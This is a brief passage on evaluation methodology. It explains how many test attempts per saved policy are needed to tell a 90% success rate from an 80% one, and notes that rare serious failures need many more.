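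The tests need enough attempts to detect a decline before it becomes severe. A designer needs about 100 attempts per saved policy to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence, and many more to detect rare but serious failures.
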